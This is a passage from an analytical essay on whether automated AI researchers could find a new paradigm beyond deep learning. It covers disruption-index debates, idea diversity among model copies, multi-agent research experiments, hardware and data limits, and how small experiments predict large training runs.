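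Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new measure doesn't separate importance from disruption. One Nobel-winning paper reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, in sodium soon after another group had made one in rubidium. The paper extended that group's discovery, and it scores −0.55 on the original index but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the new one. This is a strong objection to the new measure, but it doesn't show that the original index is reliable. Lin, Yang and Wu still disagree with the researchers they were answering about whether small teams keep their advantage when papers have equally long reference lists.

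The dispute also affects Chu and Evans's results, which use the original index. If papers in large fields have longer reference lists, part of the fall from 49% to 13% comes from the way the index works. The stability of the most-cited papers doesn't depend on the index, so it is better evidence of crowding.

The best-known use of the index is *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, which *Nature* published in 2023. Across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, it found that papers had become much less disruptive since 1945 and patents since 1980. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), by Holst, Algaba and colleagues, traced the decline to nearly a million papers with the highest possible score. A paper with no recorded references gets that score as soon as anyone cites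 it. Holst and colleagues checked 100 such papers, and 93 had references that the database had missed. As records improved, these errors became rarer and the average score fell.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, removed every paper without recorded references and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the items in the critics' sample were not research, including books by Dr. Seuss. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, raised the separate problem that the growing number of citations by itself lowers the average disruptiveness score. According to The Economist, their reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015.

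Database errors inflated the original result, but it is unsettled whether a real decline remains. Even if average disruptiveness did fall, the number of breakthroughs could still have grown. Park and colleagues also cite studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields, including AI, so growth does not always make a field more conservative.

### AI tools and the range of topics

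*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

Hao and colleagues then used a language model to place each paper in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. Equal-sized samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than other papers did. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Their best explanation for the narrowing was that AI use concentrates where data are plentiful.

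The narrowing is small, and the study can't show that AI caused it. Most of the tools were older methods for finding patterns in data, which, unlike research agents, can't choose their own questions. Hao and colleagues also excluded computer science from the study. But research agents are similarly drawn to well-measured problems, because they make progress most easily where a benchmark already exists.

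### What an anomaly would be in machine learning

Mercury's orbit was an anomaly for Newton's theory because it didn't match the theory's precise prediction. Deep learning usually doesn't predict how well a network will do on a new test, so a low benchmark score is not an anomaly in itself, and researchers can treat it as a target for the next model.

Scaling laws come closer to Newton's predictions. These formulas, fitted to smaller training runs, predict how a network's error falls as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute has cut the error by 10%, engineers expect the next one to do the same. When a large run misses the prediction, they look for a bug or poor training data, much as Le Verrier looked for a planet. If the run still fell short after every such check, the shortfall would be an anomaly in Kuhn's sense, and agents running many experiments could find it sooner than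 people would.

But a scaling law can hold perfectly while a better paradigm exists, because it only compares deep learning models with each other. Agents could therefore refine deep learning for years without finding an anomaly or learning whether something else would work better.

*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* explains AI's history in terms of bottlenecks, which slow progress without contradicting any prediction. In early machine learning, for instance, people had to curate the data and describe it in a vocabulary the machine could use. Faster research would bring a field to its next bottleneck sooner. The field might then replace its paradigm or refine it enough to get around the bottleneck.

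### Crisis, contest or new resources in 2012

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. AlexNet failed on 15.3% of the photographs, and the runner-up, which used older methods, failed on 26.2%. The 2011 winner had failed on 25.8%, so the older methods had gone a year without improving, but that is hardly a crisis.

Most researchers did not behave as if the field were in crisis. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, mainstream researchers largely failed to anticipate the shift to deep learning and regarded deep networks as impractical and theoretically inelegant. In Kuhn's account, people lose confidence in the old framework before they adopt a new one, but here much of the loss of confidence came after AlexNet had won the ImageNet competition. The nearest thing to an anomaly was the success of deep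 learning itself, since many researchers had expected gradient descent to get stuck in poor local minima.

The contest explains more, but Dotan and Milli point out that deep learning had done well in earlier competitions with much less effect. They think ImageNet changed researchers' ideas about how progress would happen, including how much compute could contribute. The result had become possible because graphics processors made large networks practical and ImageNet supplied over a million labeled pictures.

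*Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) suggests that other methods might have improved as much as deep learning with the same investment. Shared contests had driven great improvements in recognizing faces, fingerprints and voices for decades before deep learning became dominant. The essay presents its claim about other methods as an opinion, and nobody can rerun history to test it.

The most plausible explanation is that new resources made an old idea work and a public contest made its success hard to dismiss. Individual researchers could also check the result for themselves, which is why *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about Chu and Evans's study, gives deep learning as an example of a tool that can spread quickly through a large field. Ordinary research therefore helped bring about the shift, mainly by providing data and a contest that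 a rival approach could win.

More ordinary research could also have delayed the shift to deep learning. Suppose thousands of agents had spent 2011 improving the older methods and cut their error rate to 16%. AlexNet would have won by less than one percentage point, and researchers might have paid it no more attention than deep learning's earlier successes. If agents keep improving deep learning, researchers could overlook a promising rival for the same reason.

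### Which obstacles come from human careers

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientists survived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield and everyone else published more (8.6% more on average, according to the earlier working paper). Many of the new contributors came from other fields and drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

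Outsiders seem to have stayed out of the eminent scientists' fields mainly because few wanted to challenge them, and less because those scientists controlled money or journals. An AI researcher has no reputation to protect, so this obstacle may not apply to it. But Azoulay and colleagues studied normal science, and they note that earlier research gives little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept a new paradigm.

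A recent *Science* article argued that scientists' work becomes less disruptive over their careers, and Larrègue and Gingras (2026) respond to it in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. Whether or not the claim is true of people, a new copy of an AI model has had no career. The effect of team size may not apply to AI either, since Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams avoid risk partly because they need steady funding and have more reputation to lose.

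Crowding depends less on careers. Agents can read far more papers than people can, which should reduce the overload that Chu and Evans describe. But if agents propose ideas faster than anyone can test them, a promising idea may still get too little attention, for lack of experiments instead of readers. Well-measured problems would also still attract research, since researchers choose them partly because progress is easiest there, not only to earn citations.

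Human careers have also protected unpopular research. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio held university posts that let them work on neural networks while most of the field pursued other approaches. By contrast, a company can end an AI agent's unpromising project within hours.

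## Whether many AI researchers working in parallel could find a new paradigm

A company with many AI researchers could protect unpopular research by giving each agent one unlikely idea and leaving it to work. Human scientists rarely attempt risky problems that take many years, because their careers reward steady output. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI scientists could take on such problems.

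In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research says that only "double digits" of top human researchers may be driving the biggest innovations in AI, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an equally good AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a rough estimate in which the number of AI researchers grows from 30,000 to 30 million. If one unlikely idea in 10,000 leads to a new paradigm, that many researchers seem likely to find it soon, provided their ideas are different enough from each other.

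### The best of many ideas

Suppose the quality of research ideas follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures its spread, and about one idea in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the mean. If 100 researchers each have one independent idea, the best idea will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 researchers, it will be about 3.9 above.

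Copies of one model don't have independent ideas, because they share their training. The quality of copy i's idea can be written as

qᵢ = √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ

where ρ is the correlation between any two copies' ideas, C is a part that all copies share, and Eᵢ is a part peculiar to copy i. C and Eᵢ are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. More copies bring more chances of a high E but no further chances of a high C. The expected best is therefore √(1 − ρ) times the figure for independent researchers. If ρ is 0.9, that factor is √0.1, or about 0.32.

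| Researchers | Expected best, independent ideas | Expected best, correlation of 0.9 | Independent researchers who would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.8 | About 3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 5 or 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.5 | About 10 |

If the 10,000 researchers are instead 1,000 copies each of ten unrelated models, C takes ten different values. The expected best then rises from 1.2 to about 2.5, the same as for 100 independent researchers.

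Finding a new paradigm depends more on the chance of one exceptional idea than on the average result. If that idea must be four standard deviations above the mean, 10,000 independent researchers have about a 27% chance of producing it. For 10,000 copies whose results have a correlation of 0.9, the chance is about 0.2%, because their success depends almost entirely on whether the part they share happens to be very good.

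A large number of researchers is more useful when payoffs are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest. If each additional standard deviation of quality multiplies an idea's value by ten, the best of 100 independent ideas is worth roughly 300 times as much as a typical idea, and the best of 10,000 roughly 7,000 times as much. But similarity between ideas also reduces the benefit more when payoffs are heavy-tailed. With a correlation of 0.9, the best of 10,000 ideas would usually be worth only about 17 times as much as a typical one.

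These calculations assume that one number can measure an idea's quality, that all researchers are equally good, that any two copies are equally similar, and that somebody tests every idea and recognizes the best. The correlation of 0.9 is only an illustration. A more capable AI model would raise the average quality of the copies' ideas. If that average were 2.6 standard deviations above people's, the best idea from 10,000 copies would be expected to match the best from 10,000 independent people, despite the correlation. The formula also leaves out that copies can read what others have tried and choose something else.

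### Making the copies differ

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, had groups of small language models answer questions by voting or debating. Two agents that differed in their model, role or tools could match or beat 16 identical ones. Their explanation counts independent lines of reasoning instead of agents. If each new line has a chance α of uncovering missing evidence, then after K lines the share of the original uncertainty that remains is at most

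(1 − α)ᴷ

If α is 0.3, ten different lines of reasoning leave less than 3%. Sixteen agents that all reason the same way count as one line, so they may leave 70%.

The questions in that study had known answers, but a similar pattern appears when models propose ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), each additional agent made the pool of proposals more varied, but by less than a fully different agent would have. The study attributes this to the models' shared training and their tendency to reach consensus, not to a shortage of possible ideas.

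*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes three ways to make agents differ: more randomness in their output, different roles, and different training data or network designs. It warns that a model told to criticize its own work usually still has the same blind spots. In the formula above, the model's C would be unchanged, and only different training is likely to change C much.

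Singer and Garzino Demo's best example of why variety matters is research on stomach ulcers. Early studies favored excess acid as the cause, and an influential one in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. Most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation, but a few kept pursuing it, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that it was right. Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI groups to sustain such disagreements more easily than people do, without the personal friction. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats as an open question how much more copies of one model can achieve together than separately.

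### Scientists on a landscape

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon simulated how a scientific community might divide its work. Each square of a large grid represents one approach to a topic, and its height represents the significance of what that approach would reveal. The grid is flat except for two hills. The simulated scientists see only neighboring squares and move one step at a time. Followers prefer squares where others have had good results, while mavericks avoid squares that anyone has visited. The mavericks found the peaks much more reliably than the followers and explored more of the valuable squares. Adding even a few mavericks to a community of followers improved its results.

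Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson replied in 2015 that errors in the followers' rule had affected the result, and that seeking untried approaches is not always the best strategy. Johanna Thoma objected the same year that real scientists can move to distant approaches. In Thoma's version, a mix of explorers and scientists who worked close to others' discoveries did better than explorers alone, if they were flexible enough in choosing where to go.

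So the models support having some agents, but not all, avoid familiar approaches. The case for this is stronger when nearly everyone already works on the same approach, as with deep learning. But a simulated scientist learns the height of a square on reaching it, whereas researchers might need years to learn how good a new learning algorithm is.

### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested a search with no measure of progress at all in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze in which the way to the exit at first leads away from it. An ordinary evolutionary search rewards robots that finish close to the exit, and so it favors dead ends near it. Novelty search rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new:

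novelty = average distance from its final position to the nearest final positions of other robots, past and present

On the harder of two mazes, novelty search solved the problem in 39 of 40 runs and the ordinary search in three.

The maze's walls helped novelty search by limiting how many new places a robot could reach. When Lehman and Stanley removed the outer wall, novelty search mostly failed, because robots could keep finding new places outside. The space of learning algorithms has no similar limit, so agents could write new programs forever without writing one that learns anything. They would need a minimum standard as well as a reward for novelty.

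Open-ended search also generates new problems as it runs. In POET, a 2019 system by Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley, a program creates obstacle courses for simulated walkers, trains a walker on each course and tries walkers from one course on another. On some hard courses, walkers trained there from the start failed, but walkers that had first learned on other courses succeeded. A skill can therefore help with a problem that nobody had in mind when the skill developed.

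Clune proposed building AI in this way in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms. One part of the plan searches for network designs, another searches for learning algorithms, and a third creates the training problems. The search for learning algorithms could lead to a new paradigm, because nothing in the plan requires gradient descent. POET isn't an example of this, because its walkers were neural networks and its designers chose how they would learn.

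### Sixteen agents with different backgrounds

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, tested whether varied backgrounds help a team of AI researchers. All 16 researchers were copies of GPT-6 Astra, each given a profile of roughly 2,000 words on a different specialty, such as Bayesian filtering, computer caches or the stability of dynamical systems. The profile covered the specialty's mathematics, its habits of investigation and where its usual intuitions fail. The team studied linear attention, in which a network keeps a memory of fixed size, but only one profile was specifically about that subject.

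The team started from a human design, Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), and had 80 iterations to improve on it. In each iteration, one agent proposed a change and stated what result would count against it. One reviewer checked the mathematics, and another assessed the novelty and research value. The proposer revised its proposal, a separate agent wrote the code, and the system trained a network of about 150 million weights. The network's score was its average improvement over GDN2 in predicting text, answering common-sense questions and retrieving facts from a long text. The proposer then updated its private notes and shared general lessons with the team.

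Every agent had one turn in the first 16 iterations. After that, the next turn went to the available agent with the highest value of

average reward + 0.25 × √(log(all agents' turns) / own turns)

The reward was the amount by which a design beat the team's best so far, or zero if it didn't. The square root is larger for agents that have had few turns, so early failures didn't permanently exclude an agent. Each turn's weight halved every 32 iterations.

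The team trained and evaluated 63 designs. The best came at iteration 68, and Liu and colleagues named it Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN). GDN2 stores information in a matrix, whose output depends on the query. CFDN adds a vector that contributes the same context to every query. When their combined prediction of a value is wrong, the network corrects the vector first, then updates the matrix to fit the remaining error.

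Four agents contributed to this design. The linear-attention specialist added the vector, building on published work, and a specialist in adaptive filtering rescaled the corrections. One version corrected the matrix first, which improved text prediction but weakened the other two abilities. A specialist in predictive representations reversed the order, which produced CFDN.

Liu and colleagues then trained CFDN and three human designs with 1.3 billion weights and equal compute:

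| Design | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | Common-sense questions | Retrieval, artificial texts | Retrieval, real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.27 | 53.7% | 55.0% | 33.2% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 16.05 | 53.9% | 59.1% | 32.5% |
| GDN2 | 16.05 | 52.7% | 66.9% | 32.5% |
| CFDN | 15.74 | 54.5% | 67.3% | 33.4% |

CFDN came first in every column, although some of the margins are small enough to be luck. To find out which parts of the organization mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time:

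| Team | Best score in 80 iterations |
|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 0.76 |
| No private memory between turns | 0.56 |
| No disciplinary profiles | 0.54 |

Without profiles, the team found its best design at iteration 22 and never improved on it. In another run, which scored designs only on text prediction, the winning design was much better than CFDN at predicting the last word of a passage but worse on the other three measures.

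The profiles therefore seem to have kept the search from stalling, but each version of the team apparently ran only once, so a single lucky design could explain the difference. Agents also built on one another's designs almost as often without profiles. Of the proposals that named an earlier design as their starting point, 72% named another agent's, compared with 76% in the full team.

CFDN changes a component of the network. The agents could alter how the network stored, corrected and read its memory, but the rest of the network and the AdamW optimizer stayed fixed. A design also failed if its training steps took more than 1.2 times as long as GDN2's. The experiment shows that a varied team may refine deep learning for longer before it runs out of ideas, but these rules did not allow a new paradigm.

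### Whether more spending keeps paying

In July 2026 METR proposed the "expenditure horizon" as a measure of how quickly the returns to spending on agents fall. It is the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as people would for the same money. The agent achieves more than people would on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR estimated AI models' horizons for the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimated that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, based on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates. On that basis, the horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5, and zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. People had put about $250,000 of work into the contest. These horizons depend heavily on the estimated human cost. If a 1% speedup cost $10,000 of human work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $14,400.

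The stronger models kept improving as the budget grew, but each doubling brought roughly the same small gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Once it has picked every apple within reach, a second robot of the same height adds little. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a shorter post on the idea, concludes that even when one agent is as good as one person, two agents are not as good as two people. On this view, a new generation of models would bring a one-time jump in progress because it could reach higher apples.

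This weakens the case that more copies will be enough, but the evidence is limited. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. METR also says that its method suits problems with steady progress, whereas a search for a new paradigm might produce nothing for years and then a great deal at once. Even within the speedrun, a 1% speedup took people about eight times as much effort when it came from an original idea rather than a borrowed one. A company that pursues the improvements requiring the least effort will therefore mostly use borrowed ideas.

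### Recognizing the good idea

Most research ideas fail, so researchers have to find the few that work. One speedrun contributor told METR that they tried about 30 ideas over a Christmas break and one succeeded. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that an AI system generated about ten ideas for each success, and lists the cost of finding the good one as a risk of such projects.

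Suppose a company can run only a quick first test of each idea and then develops the one with the highest score. If the scores have a correlation of r with the ideas' true quality, the chosen idea's expected quality, in standard deviations above the mean, is r times that of the best idea. With r at 0.3, the top scorer among 10,000 independent ideas is expected to be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which perfect judgment would achieve with only five ideas. With r at zero, choosing by score is no better than choosing at random.

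Variety can even do harm when selection is poor. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, describe a selector's skill as a number s, which is 0 for a random choice and 1 for always picking the best answer. A varied team beats copies of the best single model only if s is greater than

s* = (B − M) / (O − M)

where B is the average quality of the best model's answers, M the average across the varied team, and O the average quality of the team's best answer. If B is 70, M is 60 and O is 80, then s* is 0.5. Selection has to capture at least half of the possible gain before variety pays.

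In an experiment on 42 tasks, a varied team won 81% of comparisons with a single model when judges picked the team's best answer, but only 18% when another model blended the team's answers into one. When separate judges did the scoring, the measured effects shrank by more than half but stayed in the same direction. The judges were comparing finished answers, which is much easier than predicting how good an undeveloped idea could become.

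People aren't reliable at judging new ideas either. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that scientists favor ideas that resemble their own and value probability over novelty, and that simple automated judges also fail at assessing hypotheses. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), peer reviewers rejected many now-famous papers for challenging established views.

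Singer and Garzino Demo would let separate groups of agents pursue different aims without a common manager, because a cautious manager might reject an unusual idea before anyone developed it. But all the groups need funding. If developing an idea far enough to judge it costs $1 million, developing 10,000 costs $10 billion. An early test that correctly eliminated 99% of them would cut the cost to $100 million, but it would have to keep any design that might eventually overtake deep learning, even one that scored far lower at first.

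## How hardware, data and compute limit which paradigms can be found

A good idea can fail an early test because the design runs slowly on today's chips, needs data that nobody has collected, or beats its rivals only when it is very large. A million extra researchers would still have the same chips, data and compute, though they might use them much better.

### Graphics processors and capsule networks

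*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost out for decades. They rely mostly on matrix multiplication, which ordinary processors (CPUs) did badly because all the numbers had to pass through a single channel to and from memory. The languages AI researchers favored, LISP and Prolog, also suited logical rules better than neural networks.

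Engineers developed graphics processors for video games and animation, and in the 2000s researchers began training neural networks on them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once, so it is fastest when those calculations don't depend on each other and it rarely has to wait for memory. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications but only two million input numbers, because each number is used in 1,000 multiplications. Adding the same matrices uses each number only once, so the GPU spends most of its time waiting for memory.

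Capsule networks, an image-recognition design that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published in 2017, are poorly suited to this hardware. A capsule is a small group of units that describes one part of an object, such as a nose and its tilt. Each capsule predicts what the whole object looks like, and the network sends the capsule's output mainly to the larger capsule where its prediction agrees with the others. Finding that agreement takes several rounds, each of which depends on the last and rescales many short lists of numbers. Hooker reports that these steps run reasonably well on CPUs but that performance drops sharply on GPUs and Google's AI chips.

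*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) traces such problems to kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a chip. Engineers have optimized large, inflexible kernels for the usual calculations, so unusual research ideas are harder to try. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it.

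Capsule networks may also have failed because the idea itself was weak. *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021) points out that nobody had made the comprehensive comparisons needed to support their supposed advantages. But such comparisons take longer when the networks train slowly, so unsuitable chips can also delay the discovery that an idea is bad.

Capsule networks suit today's chips poorly even though they still learn by gradient descent, and a new paradigm might be a worse fit. Hooker notes that the brain learns through local changes, without deep learning's global updates. Hooker also lists brain-like chips among the projects that struggle for funding because they have no immediate commercial use.

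### Text that people had already written

Nobody has to label text for pre-training, because the next word serves as the right answer. Pre-training became practical on a large scale because people had already put an enormous amount of text online for other reasons. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A public version of that collection has about nine billion tokens.

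Patel and Han's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, mentioned earlier, shows how much the choice of text matters. They trained small models using combinations of public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. These figures depend on the test, which consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on a collection that included computer code, patents and legal opinions did much worse on it than models trained on the Reddit pages. Patel and Han also point out that the web is finite, so better filtering can bring only limited gains.

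A paradigm that learned from years of continuous physical experience would have no comparable archive. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that agents could still develop such a paradigm inside a data center, because learning algorithms transfer better than trained networks. For example, the algorithm that mastered chess also mastered Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. This is a good reason to think agents could begin with simulated tasks, though they would still need tasks that reward the right ability.

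Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax", a disadvantage AI researchers would face if they left deep learning. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. A new paradigm would have none of these, and a few AI-written papers wouldn't replace them, because models need many examples to learn a concept well. Agents would therefore be worse at improving the new paradigm than the old one, at least at first. Claude Fable 5's failure to match SDPO, even when given the paper, is a small sign of this problem.

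Agents could write the missing tutorials and examples themselves, but this would take compute. Forethought expects the shortage to slow progress but not prevent it, and to no longer matter once AI learns from as few examples as people do. Until then, the shortage gives companies another reason to prefer refining deep learning.

### Removing innovations one at a time

According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language model pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern transformer and replaced parts such as the optimizer, the activation function or the representation of word order with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error.

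None of these parts made training even twice as efficient. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM to the transformer, made it 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million weights. They fitted a curve to the error of each design above the lowest error possible on that text, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

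transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the transformer's remaining error by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. The transformer's efficiency advantage therefore nearly doubles with each tenfold increase. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one error level and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute used for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that even an early type of transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

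The other large gain came from a new rule for dividing compute between network size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using extra compute mostly for larger networks. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the amount of text should grow as fast as the network, and this change was worth another factor of 3.7 by 2023. The 2020 advice was wrong partly because it was based on small models.

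All the innovations together made training about 3,360 times as efficient, or nearly 12 doublings, and these two changes account for more than ten of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each token, probably belongs with these two. Other studies found that its advantage also grows with compute. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* suggests that better data and a few such scale-dependent innovations may explain most of the measured progress.

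The totals are uncertain because they are extrapolated from runs of around 10¹⁷ operations to more than 10²². If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860 times. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTM's results. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied these assumptions, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain.

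Today's agents mostly produce component changes, which contributed little to efficiency in this study. Their effect on efficiency understates the value of some of them, because they keep very large training runs from breaking down. The biggest gain came from an architecture change, so automated research might need to produce more architecture changes to continue the past rate of progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their compute was growing and they were looking for such methods. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have found other methods. We therefore can't conclude from past inventions that an invention must be scale-dependent to be useful.

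### A better method that fails every cheap test

Suppose a familiar method's error is 2 × C^(−0.05) above the lowest possible error, and a new method's is 2.5 × C^(−0.08) above it. C is the amount of compute, where 1 is the amount used by one small experiment.

| Compute | Familiar method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 10,000 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
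| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The new method overtakes the familiar one at about 1,700 units of compute. At a million units, the familiar method would need 46 times as much compute to match it. But an agent that tests every idea with 100 units or fewer, and keeps only those that beat the familiar method, will always reject the new one.

The best choice of training data also seems to depend on the amount of compute. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms cite a study in which removing low-quality text improved training when compute was limited, but removing nothing was best when there was enough compute. A company that relied on small experiments would filter its data and end up with a worse large model.

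The transformer may have had a crossing point too. Its fitted curve meets the LSTM's at roughly 10¹³ operations, about what a desktop computer could do in a day in the late 1990s, when the LSTM was new. That is far below the range Gundlach and colleagues measured, so it isn't evidence that the transformer would have done worse than the LSTM at smaller scales. They mention only as a possibility that some methods do worse at small scale.

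### The transformer's modest budget

By 2017 the transformer's advantage was easy to see without a large experiment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models whose makers described them in detail. It estimates the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

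| Innovation | Year | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

All the experiments in the transformer paper ran on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100, a widely used AI chip, could do the same number of operations in about 11 hours at full speed. Half of the 36 innovations would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s.

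Gundlach and colleagues' experiments strengthen this reply. Three days on eight 2017-model GPUs were enough to run their final comparisons and show that the transformer improved faster with compute than the LSTM did. A group with little money can therefore detect a scale-dependent innovation if it compares models of several sizes.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier work behind each idea and most later tests at larger scale. If only one idea in 30 works, as one NanoGPT contributor found, the search takes far more compute than the successful paper reports. The compute used to develop new innovations, excluding those that needed hardly any, also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. This growth doesn't prove that later ideas required more compute, because researchers who have more tend to use it, and Barnett thinks many could have managed with less.

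*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports on Epoch AI's interviews with eight researchers about automating their work. One concern from the interviews was that agents running their own experiments would need a lot of compute. Two researchers also stressed the work of organizing training across many chips, which matters greatly at large budgets but is described less fully in published research. An agent can learn little about this work from small experiments. AI researchers still disagree about how far many small experiments can replace a few large ones.

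### Predicting large runs from small ones

In the small runs of the made-up example, the new method's disadvantage shrinks from 0.50 to 0.14 as compute rises from 1 to 100 units. An agent that tracks this trend could keep the method even though it did worse in every test.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, think researchers often miss such trends because they don't tune small models enough. The team trained models with 4 to 34 million weights, trying many combinations of settings such as the learning rate, and used the best results to predict the error of larger models. They saw no pattern with four combinations per size, and the pattern was still too unreliable to use with 16. It became clear with 64, but they needed 256 for accurate predictions.

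Small models are harder to tune. Only 7.9% of the combinations of settings came close to the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million, so a good design can look bad in a small test because of an unlucky setting. But the smallest models took less than an hour to train on one GPU, which makes it practical to try hundreds of combinations. Lourie and colleagues used their method to settle where a transformer should rescale its internal values, which had taken the field years to work out. They found that rescaling before each main calculation works better as models grow.

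One of the clearest ways automated research could help a rival to deep learning is by working out how to tune and scale it. People spent years learning to do this for transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues think other designs might need a similar effort. Agents could make that effort for many neglected designs, including ones that no human group would spend years on.

Extrapolation has limits, though. If the agent in the example measured the new method's exponent as 0.07 instead of 0.08, it would put the crossing point at 70,000 units instead of 1,700. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors build up in this way. Their largest test model had 268 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading models. They also tried to find formulas for how the best settings change with size, but none worked consistently, so theory can't yet replace the experiments.

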